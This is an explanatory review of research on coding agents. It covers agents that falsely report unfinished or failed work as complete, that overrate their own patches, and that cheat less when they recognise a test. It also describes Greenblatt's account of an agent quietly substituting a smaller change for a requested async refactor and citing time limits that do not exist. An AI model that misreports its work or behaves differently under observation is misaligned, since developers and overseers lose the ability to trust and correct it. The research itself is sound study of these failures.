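In a larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions from SWE-chat and from chat histories that developers had placed in public repositories. They counted only problems that developers complained about or corrected, and found 16,118 such episodes. In 22.58% of these, or about 3,640, the agent misreported the status of its work, so at most 18% of sessions contained such an episode.

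This method misses the false reports that matter most, the ones nobody caught. If the shop's developer in the invented storage session never looked at the accountants' export, the session would not be counted. The method also misses cases where the developer noticed the problem and fixed it without mentioning it.

Tang and colleagues report that inaccurate self-reporting makes up a growing share of these episodes. But the rate of episodes per user message fell over the same period, so a larger share doesn't necessarily mean more false reports. The increase is also not statistically significant when the researchers analyze code-editor and command-line sessions separately. Misreporting makes up a larger share of episodes on the command line (26.66%, against 20.36% in editors), and command-line sessions became more common in the later data, which may explain part of the trend.

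### How little of a session the report covers

Developers have trouble noticing false claims partly because agents' final messages leave out most of what the agents did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared final messages with 355,942 tool calls from SWE-chat and found that the messages mentioned only about one action in eleven. When they gave a model only the final message and asked it to reconstruct the kinds of action the agent had taken, it recovered roughly a fifth of the log. Final messages were no fuller in sessions that later needed human correction, and developers could not use a sparse message as a warning sign.

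This measures brevity rather than dishonesty. A useful summary leaves out most of the files an agent opened and most of the commands it ran. The method also overcounts omissions. It matches each claim to at most one action, so "I updated all forty callers" would count as one reported edit and thirty-nine unreported ones. It also compares only the last message with the whole session, even if the agent described its earlier work in earlier messages.

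Information missing from an agent's report matters to a developer if it would have changed their next step. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compares the instructions that follow from a report alone with those that follow from the report plus the missing facts. In the storage session, knowing about the six export files would change the developer's instructions, but seeing the list of files the agent searched would not.

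### Failed tasks that agents report as successes

Another way to count false claims is to start with tasks an agent is known to have failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied what agents said at the end of such tasks and called claims of success "false success". For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of one.

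Advani first used tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agents failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs and falsely claimed success in 616 of those failures (35.6%). The rate of false claims ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model's written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

False success accounted for 45% of failures in airline tasks and 48% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that independent checking may discourage false claims, but only telecom allowed it, and telecom also differs from the other domains in other ways.

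The second test, AppWorld, is closer to coding. Agents operate simulated apps for email, payments and shopping, and record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded result. This figure calls for more caution than the tau2-bench one because the models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are old, and because Advani excluded runs that recorded nothing and two agent designs that always recorded success.

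Advani also asked five models to judge whether tau2-bench agents had succeeded. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when given the full task specification. The models tended to take a confident closing message as evidence of success. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a similar problem when they used a model to check agents' claims against the logs. They reviewed 99 of its verdicts by hand and found that it had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human coder considered unsupported. They therefore did not draw any conclusion about how often agents' claims were false.

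Given these results, it matters how each of the other studies used its judge. OverclaimBench is the least exposed to judge error, because its judge receives a list of the untouched files. Transluce's judge had to find the evidence in the transcript. The study's detailed rubric and the second model's review of severe cases should help, but its 34.7% is less secure than a programmatic count would be. Yang and colleagues relied on human annotation for their 37.24%.

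### Why 2%, 37% and 80% do not conflict

The main figures look less contradictory next to the groups they describe.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Severe overselling | 4,788 SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |
| Transluce | Any overselling | The same sessions | 34.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one unfaithful claim | 435 SWE-chat work reports | 37.2% |
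| Tang and colleagues | Inaccurate self-reporting | 16,118 problems that developers raised | 22.6% |
| Advani | False success | 1,730 failed customer-service runs | 35.6% |
| Advani | False success | 1,879 failed AppWorld runs with a recorded result | 75.8% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Overclaim or omission | 774 incomplete file reviews | 80.4% |

Suppose a developer gives an agent 100 jobs. The agent leaves ten unfinished but reports eight of those as complete, and in two of the eight, broken code goes into live use. Its rate of false completion claims is 80% of unfinished jobs, 8% of all jobs, or 2% of all jobs if only the two severe cases count.

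The figures in the real studies change in much the same way. Advani's figure is 35.6% of failed runs but 6.2% of all customer-service runs, because the agents succeeded at most of them. The OverclaimBench figure falls less, from 80.4% of runs with unread files to 54.6% of all runs, because agents left files unread in two-thirds of them. Transluce's figure is either 34.7% or 1.8% of the same sessions, depending on the severity threshold.

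The task also matters, because an agent reviewing 519 documents has many chances to skip something and no quick test to reveal that it did, while an agent fixing a small bug may run one test and accurately report that it passed. OverclaimBench also counts every omission, whereas Transluce's judge probably missed many.

The 80% figure is most relevant to a developer who wonders whether an agent that reported no gaps in a long review really left none. The results of about a third are a better starting point for deciding how much routine checking an ordinary team needs, which also depends on how serious a mistake would be. The similarity between 34.7% and 37.2% is mildly reassuring, but the two research teams used the same collection of sessions and different definitions, so part of it may be luck.

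### What developers' own tests show

AI companies now look for this behaviour themselves and describe it in system cards, their published reports on testing new models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims". Anthropic also acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model may pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

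After its earlier model o3 made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI introduced training on impossible tasks that rewarded admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. The training may have helped with impossible tasks but not with tedious ones that the agent could have finished.

Other honesty results in system cards are less relevant than they sound. Anthropic's September 2026 card describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, but the pressure comes from system prompts that ask the model to assert something it knows to be false. A coding agent that falsely claims to have read 240 proofs does so without being asked to.

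*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post that peralice calls very tentative, gives some early evidence about the newer Claude Fable 5.2. On tasks that offered a tempting way to cheat, the model cheated in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Peralice at first thought some of Fable's cases were grading errors, because its descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. On closer inspection, the descriptions gave different numbers from the code, and the differences changed what the solutions did. Fable seemed to overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5.

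The same post gives a reason for caution about any laboratory result. On one task, Fable's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's own finding that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a substantive choice, in 43% of audit transcripts. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look more honest in a system card than in a developer's repository. OverclaimBench has the same weakness. Smyth and colleagues point out that its rates are too low if models overclaim more when they think nobody is watching.

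## Inflated ratings of their own work

Coding agents also judge the quality of code, as when the agent in the storage session called the existing design "clean and robust". Two errors can inflate such judgements. One is overconfidence, where the agent expects code to work more often than it does, whoever wrote it. The other is self-attribution bias, where the agent is more lenient towards code that seems to be its own. An agent can have either without the other, so researchers test for them separately.

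### The overconfidence gap

The overconfidence gap is an agent's average predicted chance of success minus its actual success rate. For example, if an agent writes ten patches and predicts each one's chance of passing the project's tests, the gap is the average of those predictions minus the fraction of patches that pass.

| Patch | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
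| Predicted chance | 95% | 90% | 88% | 85% | 80% | 76% | 74% | 70% | 64% | 58% |
| Result | fail | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail |

The predictions average 78%, but only four of the ten patches pass, so the gap is 38 percentage points.

Researchers use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure whether an agent can tell its good patches from its bad ones, which the gap doesn't show. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give about 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. With four passes and six failures, there are 24 ways to pair a pass with a failure. Patch B is rated above five of the failures, D above four, F above three and H above two. The pass has the higher rating in 14 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.58.

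If the agent subtracted 38 points from every prediction, the gap would vanish and the AUROC would still be 0.58. The developer could estimate how many patches would fail, but would have little idea which ones to check.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared predicted with actual success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks whose solutions average 107 lines across 4.1 files. One copy of a model attempted each task, and another copy estimated the chance of success. The estimator could read files and the project's history but not run code.

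The estimator saw only the task and the repository before the work began. It then saw what the coding agent had done by 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps, and finally the finished patch. The researchers also tried an adversarial version of the final prompt, which instructed the estimator to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after, with the adversarial prompt |
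|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The estimators reviewed each patch in a new conversation, where it was presented as another agent's work, so self-attribution can't explain much of this. The errors were also mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

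Estimates of the chance of success fell as the work went on. Claude's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its actual success rate. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". Confidence fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, so the drop is not a useful warning of failure. When the estimator had a finished patch instead of a partial run, Claude's average was 61%.

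A finished patch can be reassuring simply because it looks plausible. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the agent started, the estimator put the chance of success at 45% and identified the main risk as the agent not knowing the exact name of an internal browser setting. After reading the patch, the estimator judged the logic sound and raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

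For all three models, the AUROC was slightly higher before the work than after it: 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini. With 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that reading the patch helped the estimators pick out the failures.

The adversarial prompt did better on some patches. In a task for Open Library, an online book catalogue, the patch added one line so that searches would fetch an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer gave it 85%. The adversarial reviewer, which was told to look for bugs, noticed that a later function would drop the identifier from the response, and gave it 25%. That patch failed too. But the adversarial reviewer gave another failed patch 85%.

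For GPT, the adversarial prompt worked much like subtracting 38 points in the ten-patch example. It lowered estimates by 11 points on patches that passed and 12 on patches that failed, which improved the average but not the ranking. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on patches that passed and 16 on patches that failed, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. This suggests the prompt helped those two models find real faults, although these differences are not statistically significant either. The adversarial review cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

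The size of these gaps depends partly on how hard the tasks were. An agent that always answered 70% would have a gap of 48 points on tasks it solves 22% of the time, but no gap on tasks it solves 70% of the time. The estimators also couldn't run tests, while working coding agents usually can. The figures are good evidence that these models overestimated their chances on difficult work, but the gap may not be the same on routine fixes.

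*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence exceeded success rates. As a possible explanation, it suggests that an agent that has already committed to an action has an incentive to justify it. This can't fully explain the overconfidence, since Kaddour and colleagues' estimators were about as overconfident before any code was written.

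### Overconfidence in newer models

Tests from the second half of 2026 still find overconfidence, with one exception. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 points on two benchmarks. Two small models overestimated theirs by more, Tmax-9B by 22 and 24 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. Every model lowered its predictions on the harder benchmark, but by less than its success rate fell.

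On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18% chance of success and solved it once in 32 attempts, which was a reasonable forecast. But when it reviewed those attempts, it scored 31 as successes.

GPT-5.6 Sol also overrates its answers to questions. In one test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), it gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of them were right.

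In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt programs from a compiled copy and its documentation, then scored their own work from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these scores with the percentage of hidden tests each program passed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 overrated their work by an average of 20 points, and often gave themselves about 80 even when the program did badly. In a later experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s on several runs that passed less than half of the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. For example, it gave itself 86 on two runs that passed 99.5% and 96.7% of the tests.

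Opus 5 may have become a more cautious judge of its own work, but there are other possible explanations. It scored 96.8% on these tasks, against 82.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had very little room to overrate itself. The agents were also asked only "How well did you do?" and weren't told that the scale was the share of hidden tests passed, so one that took off marks for untidy code might answer 86 without misjudging anything. And both models overrated themselves on the source code of the PHP language, where they gave themselves about 70 but scored 7% and 14.5%.

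### The same patch in three places

To measure self-attribution bias, researchers keep the code the same and change where it appears in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, did this with ten models and three arrangements:

- **Fresh context:** in a new conversation, the user's message contains the patch and asks for a rating.
- **Previous turn:** the patch appears as the model's own last message, and the user then asks for a rating.
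- **Same turn:** the model writes the patch and rates it in a single response.

In the main coding test, models wrote patches for real GitHub issues that a weaker model had failed to fix, and the projects' tests showed which patches worked. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh context, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn and to 0.89 when it was in the same turn as the rating. These scores mean that GPT-5 rated a broken patch above a working one in about 1%, 8% and 11% of pairs, respectively.

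The 0.99 is surprisingly high compared with the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for finished patches. The two teams used different tasks and models, and Khullar and colleagues gave their models the relevant files directly. A developer therefore shouldn't expect near-perfect reviews from a fresh context. The drop is the more useful result because the same model was rating its own work throughout.

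The change of position raised the ratings of wrong patches the most, which is why the AUROC fell. A uniform rise of two points would have left the ranking unchanged. Part of the reason may be that a correct patch already scoring 9 out of 10 has little room to rise. Khullar and colleagues also suggest that producing the code acts as a commitment that biases later judgement. This bias has little effect on the rating of a correct patch, which the evidence already supports, but it can outweigh the evidence against a wrong one.

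The same thing happened with security. The researchers planted comments in the code with unsafe instructions, such as to build a database query in a way that lets attackers insert their own commands, and kept only the patches in which the model followed them. In one of these settings, a model was five times more likely to approve the unsafe patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work.

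In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak was its own action. Large swings in the opposite direction, towards rating its own action as riskier, were five to ten times less common.

These tests were short and simple. Khullar and colleagues didn't study long sessions with many turns, or sessions in which the harness had compacted the conversation. The newest models they tested were from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so the bias may be larger or smaller in current agents.

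### Why position matters more than the author's name

Knowing that it wrote the code seems to explain little of a model's leniency towards it. When Khullar and colleagues put a patch in a fresh context and told the model either "you wrote this" or "another model wrote this", average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Anthropic found something similar when it told Claude models that Claude had written a transcript. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model and Opus 4.6 favoured such transcripts by less than 0.2 points out of 10, though the older Haiku 4.5 showed a clearer bias.

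Position isn't enough by itself either. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even if the conversation presented them as Sonnet's own earlier output. In the coding tests, the bias was strongest when the patch was in the model's turn and the model had actually written it. Khullar and colleagues take this as a sign that models recognise their own output in some way. In some computer-use scenarios, however, ratings shifted even though the researchers had written the actions themselves.

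Testing self-review on a fixed set of patches from other models can mislead companies, because the reviewer looks reliable in the test but does worse when it reviews its own work in a real session.

Khullar and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different amounts of hidden reasoning before it rated the security of its code, and found that longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. A plausible reason is that the extra reasoning happens in the same conversation, where the patch still appears as the model's own work. In line with this, *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that a second review in a new session did better than a second review in the original one, although the two reviews also used different languages.

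Labels can still matter where there is no right answer. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each pick 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. The models then rated the selections on a seven-point scale. The researchers labelled each selection, often falsely, as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model".

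All ten models gave higher ratings to selections labelled as their own. The average rating was about 4.9 with that label and 4.5 with the other, and the selection's true source made almost no difference.

The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. A difference of 0.4 on a seven-point scale is proportionally about as large as the half-point differences that Khullar and colleagues treated as small. Code also gives a judge firmer evidence than a list of story ingredients does.

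### When a high rating is deserved

If an agent's patches are better than most, its high ratings of them are accurate. This possibility undermines much of the early research on self-preference, the tendency of a model to choose its own text when it compares several.

In Kaddour and colleagues' study, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches more likely to succeed than Gemini's. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT's patches did succeed more often, so at least some of the preference was deserved, and GPT's higher rating of its own work was not necessarily favouritism. Both models were far too optimistic about both sets of patches.

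*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) looked at cases where a judge model chose its own answer even though the other answer was better. This might not be favouritism, because a model that gets a maths question wrong may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right, and so pick the wrong one whoever wrote it.

The researchers therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge voted for the replacement just as often, the original vote was not self-preference. They applied this check to four earlier studies and found that an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference arose because the judge had difficulty evaluating the answers. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Some bias remained, especially in a few models. Gemma-2-9B gave its own worse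 answers 43.5% of the vote on one dataset, and 22.9 percentage points of that remained after the correction.

Later studies also find that self-preference is small or absent. When Chae and colleagues removed the labels and corrected for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, they found no overall self-preference among the eight models that used the scale properly. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models graded conversations about images. After similar corrections, each favoured its own, by an average of only 2.6 points out of 100. The most lenient judge scored about 32 points higher than the strictest, so the choice of judge affected scores far more than self-preference did.

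This objection applies less to the evidence for self-attribution bias. The patch is identical in the fresh context and in the previous turn, so its quality can't explain a difference in the ratings. The models in the main coding test also had little chance to learn things about a patch that a stranger wouldn't know, because they wrote each one in a single step and ran nothing. If writing the code had given them useful knowledge, their ratings should have become better at separating good patches from bad ones, but they became worse. In real work, an author often does know more than a stranger, and an agent that has just run the tests has good reason to be more confident.

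The overconfidence gap avoids the objection more simply. It compares the prediction with what happened, so there is no gap if the confidence is deserved.

### The self-correction blind spot

Models may also fail to fix mistakes in their own text that they would fix in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls this the self-correction blind spot. The test puts the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own output, and checks whether the model corrects it. The blind spot rate averaged 64.5% across models, and was still 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the stronger models at the time.

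The models usually had the knowledge they needed, because they corrected the same error when it came from outside their own output. Adding just the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), which summarizes this research.

The blind spot and self-attribution bias both depend on where the text appears, but the blind spot is a failure to correct errors, while self-attribution bias is a generous rating. A model could give its patch 4 out of 10 and still not fix it. Extra thought also affects them differently, since "Wait" greatly reduced the blind spot but a larger reasoning budget did little to reduce self-attribution bias. One possible reason is that "Wait" prompts the model to look for a mistake, as the adversarial prompt does, whereas a larger budget only lets it continue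 for longer.

### Praise for mediocre design

Nearly all of these experiments need a right answer, or at least a score, and the quality of a design often has neither. In March 2026, an Anthropic engineer building a system for long coding runs reported that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person would find it obviously mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can show whether a page is distinctive. By default, Claude tended to produce layouts that worked but were safe and predictable. A separate evaluator was also generous at first, but the engineer found it easier to make sceptical than the agent that had done the work.

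This is one engineer's experience, without counts or a comparison group, and the verdict of "mediocre" partly reflects that engineer's taste. But it fits the experiments reasonably well. If agents misjudge patches that a test can prove wrong, we have little reason to expect them to judge better when no test exists.

The agent's description of the storage design as "clean and robust" is this kind of verdict. Khullar and colleagues' coding tests covered correctness, security and approval, but not how well a program was structured. A developer could apply their method by pasting the storage code into a new conversation and asking for another rating. A much lower rating would suggest self-attribution bias. A second high rating would be harder to interpret, because the design might be good or the model might overrate designs in general.

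## Reluctance to undertake large architectural changes

The agent in the storage job first argued for a lock instead of a database, then agreed to the redesign and left it unfinished. A frustrated developer might call all of this resistance, a word that covers four different behaviours. The evidence is much stronger for some of them than for others.

| Behaviour | Example from the storage job | Evidence |
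|---|---|---|
| Open objection: the agent argues against the rework | "A redesign would be very risky for little gain" | Anecdotes |
| Quiet substitution: the agent delivers a smaller change as if it were the rework | Writing a database layer that nothing uses, and reporting a migration | Detailed cases, but no rate |
| Missed need: the agent doesn't see that the structure is the problem | Tidying the names of the storage functions when asked to improve them | Benchmark results, which are hard to interpret |
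| Partial rework: the agent starts the job and leaves it half done | Moving thirty-four of forty callers | Benchmark results and detailed cases |

### Open objection

No published study seems to have measured how often coding agents argue against a rework that a developer has asked for. Refactoring benchmarks can't easily measure this, because the agent works alone and the grader scores only the code. A proper test would also need both justified and unjustified requests, since an agent is right to object to a rework that isn't justified.

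The remaining evidence is anecdotal. Some developers describe agents that estimate a large change will take weeks, suggest a small fix instead, and then finish the large change the same day once told to go ahead. People repeat these stories because they are funny, and nobody counts the sessions in which the agent made a large change without hesitating.

Greenblatt reports on the Redwood Research blog that when his agents failed at something difficult but probably possible, they often claimed that it was impossible or that some fundamental obstacle prevented it. When a reviewing agent pointed out that they had skipped part of a task, they cited time limits that didn't exist or called the missing part future work. They were much more responsive when a human user even hinted that something needed doing. If that is typical, agents may make more excuses to other agents than to developers.

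Other practitioners report no such trouble. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) examines what several prominent developers have written about their working habits. One of them, Steinberger, spends about 20% of his time on refactoring and has agents do all of it, including restructuring files and removing duplicated code. Another, Ronacher, finds refactoring so easy with agents that the code ends up better organised than it otherwise would, provided the developer knows what they are doing. Both developers decide when to refactor, so their accounts show that agents will refactor on request, but not that agents would suggest it.

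### The async refactoring case

Greenblatt also gives a detailed example of quiet substitution. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 to refactor some Python code to be asynchronous ("async"), so that a function could pause while waiting for something and let other work continue. The existing code mostly ran one step at a time, with some use of threads. He also wanted to be able to interrupt the program at various points.

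The agent began with a plan that listed the refactors, the code to change and the need to test the changes. Greenblatt thought the plan made it pretty clear that the goal was to change how the whole repository worked.

The agent then wrote async versions of most of the functions alongside the old ones, but it didn't make the program use them. It added no interruption points and did no testing. The existing tests passed only because they were still running the old code. When Greenblatt checked quickly, things didn't work.

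In its report, the agent called this an "Additive approach" and said the old versions remained "for backward compatibility". Adding new code beside the old is a reasonable way to start a migration, and developers often keep the old version running until they have moved its callers across, then delete it. The agent had only added the new code, but it described the result as a design choice.

Greenblatt asked how the code now worked, and the agent didn't mention the missing parts. When he asked whether it had actually refactored the code to use async, it acknowledged that it had not. He then told it explicitly to remove the old versions and make everything async. The agent did some of this and again finished without mentioning what was left. Greenblatt needed several more prompts to check whether everything was complete.

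In Greenblatt's account, the agent first substitutes a smaller change for the refactor, then leaves the refactor itself half done. Both times, its report omits the work it left undone. The agent never argues that the refactor is a bad idea, so a developer who expected it to object would have missed its resistance.

Greenblatt suspects the tests were part of the reason. They called the old functions, so the agent had to edit the tests or let them fail, and he thinks training may have penalized both. He calls this a guess, and thinks the case involves a lack of ability as well as misalignment.

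### Large refactorings with detailed instructions

*CODETASTE* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests how agents handle large refactorings. It uses 100 refactorings that human developers made in 87 open-source projects. On average, the developers changed 92 files and about 2,600 lines per refactoring.

The score is the share of pattern-matching rules the agent satisfies, or zero if the project's tests do worse than they did with the original code and the human solution. The rules, about 81 per task, check for code that the refactoring should have introduced and code that it should have removed. Each task has about 1,600 tests on average.

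Suppose the storage rework had ten such rules. An agent that satisfied seven would score 70% if the tests still passed and 0% if they didn't. An agent that changed nothing would pass every test but still score 0%. This scoring would catch much of what the tests missed in Greenblatt's case.

Each task comes in two versions. One gives the agent a detailed description of the refactoring, averaging about 1,900 characters. The other gives only a focus area in about 38 characters, such as "Improve internal organization and naming". For the short version, Thillen and colleagues also tested two planning setups. In one, the agent wrote a plan first. In the other, it wrote several plans, and a model that knew the human solution chose the plan closest to it.

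| Model | Detailed instructions | Focus area only | Focus area, one plan first | Focus area, best of several plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.6% | 7.9% | 15.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 34.4% | 7.2% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.1% | 6.2% | 10.7% | 10.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.5% | 7.0% | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 10.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

With detailed instructions, GPT-5.2 satisfied 89% of the rules on average and passed the test check on 76 of the 100 tasks. Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 67% and passed on 43. These models attempted changes across dozens of files when someone else had already decided on the new structure.

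Partial reworks were common, though. On average, Sonnet failed 37% of the rules about removing old code, and GPT-5.2 failed 11%. Thillen and colleagues stopped any run that reached $11, but only three of Sonnet's runs did, so the spending limit can't explain most of the gap.

Sonnet did better on the rules about introducing new code, failing 21% of them. This looks like the additive approach again, but the scoring exaggerates the difference. An agent satisfies a rule about new code by using the new pattern once, but it has to remove every instance of an old pattern to satisfy a rule about old code. An agent that moved thirty-four of forty callers would satisfy the rule about the database and fail the rule about the old files.

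### Choosing the refactoring

When the agents had only a focus area, none scored above 7.9%. Their changes were also smaller than those in the human solutions. GPT-5.2 edited about 630 lines on average, compared with about 1,950 in the human solutions (both counts exclude documentation, configuration and similar edits).

In one case study, the human developers of Mockito, a Java testing library, had split one large package into five and renamed several core classes. When asked to improve the organisation and naming, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet mostly corrected misspelt class names. But when GPT-5.2 followed the best of its several plans, it reorganised the code into all five packages, across more than 60 files.

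A second case looks more like an agent quietly substituting a small change for a large one. The developers of Amazon's AWS command-line tool had replaced an outside testing package with Python's built-in equivalent in 178 test files. The agents' instruction was "Update test mocking dependencies". GPT-5.2 edited two shared files and added a compatibility shim, a piece of code that makes requests for the old package work with the new one, but left the old import lines in all 178 files. Thillen and colleagues consider this a way of avoiding the refactoring, but it arguably satisfied the short instruction, and some maintainers would prefer the smaller diff.

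The number of files doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. On a task to modernise type declarations in gqlgen, a library for the Go programming language, GPT-5.2 replaced the old notation in 231 files and scored 100% without planning first. The task involved as many files as a major redesign but required almost no design decisions.

The low scores also reflect reasonable disagreement. For Bytebase, a database tool, the instruction was "Refactor routing system". The human developers had standardised the names of page routes in the web interface. Sonnet reorganised the routing code on the server, which the instruction also allowed, and scored 0%. A score of 7.9% therefore means that agents rarely made the same choices as the original developers, but it doesn't measure how often they missed a rework that the project needed.

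Planning first nearly doubled GPT-5.2's score, from 7.9% to 15.1%, and made its patches more than twice as large. This suggests that its smaller patches without a plan were partly a habit and not just a limit on ability. But the average gain across the five models was only 2.2 percentage points, and MiniMax's score fell by half. MiniMax's patches stayed at about 300 lines with or without a plan, so planning may help only if it leads the agent to attempt larger changes. With 100 tasks, differences of a few points could be chance.

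Agents' preference for small edits is much weaker in everyday work. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) found that low-level changes, such as renaming a variable, made up 27.6% of agents' refactorings and 24.4% of human developers'. This comparison covers only refactorings that took place, so it leaves out any larger ones the agents should have suggested.

### Flaws that spread across files

An agent may also recognise a structural problem but fix only the part it is working on. Developers call signs of poor structure "code smells". One example is logic copied into several files, so that every later change to it has to be made in each one.

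For *SmellBench*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent to add code smells to clean code from seven Python projects while keeping the tests passing. They then asked agents to repair the code. In each of the 294 cases, they told the agent at least which files were involved and what type of smell to look for. A model judged the repairs, and the tests showed whether the code still worked.

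The best combination was the Qwen Code harness with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It passed the tests in 94% of cases and identified the right class or method in 89%, but it scored 50 out of 100 for eliminating the code smell, compared with 97 for the original clean code. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to agents concentrating on local smells and missing the connections between files.

The agents knew where to look, so this is better evidence of partial repair than of failure to notice that repair was needed. It also shows that passing tests is weak evidence of sound structure. The agents had 20 minutes per case and each combination ran only once, so the exact scores matter less than the gap between working code and repaired code.

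Most of these smells are smaller than a whole program's architecture, but Dinu and colleagues (2026) tested the repair of architectural smells specifically. According to the summary in *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026), some of the smells that detection tools reported were false alarms, and aggressive repair could introduce new smells. An agent may therefore be right to decline to fix a reported smell.

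### The time estimate

When an agent does object openly, its case usually runs roughly like this:

1. The rework will take weeks.
2. It will break behaviour that works today.
3. The present design is adequate.
4. A local patch is therefore the better choice.

Studies of time estimates are relevant to the first premise. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed the agents on the tasks in separate runs. The forecasts were too high on 83% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, 66% for GPT-6 Astra and 63% for Claude Fable 5.1.

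The typical overestimates were fairly modest, at about 3 times for Sol, 1.4 times for Astra and 1.3 times for Fable. Each agent's median forecast was 15 minutes, while the median run took 6 minutes for Sol, 10 for Astra and 13 for Fable. Errors of this size would not lead an agent to forecast a month for an afternoon's work.

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) found larger errors in older models' time estimates on 68 tasks that took 1 to 90 seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times too high and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too high. On six longer agent tasks, one of which was refactoring old code, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 5 to 10.

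GPT-5 also seemed to judge time by how difficult a task sounded. Garikaparthi chose 11 pairs in which the task labelled harder took less time, and GPT-5 identified the longer task in only two. "Redesign the architecture" sounds difficult, so the same tendency might inflate the time estimate for a rework that is mostly repetitive editing.

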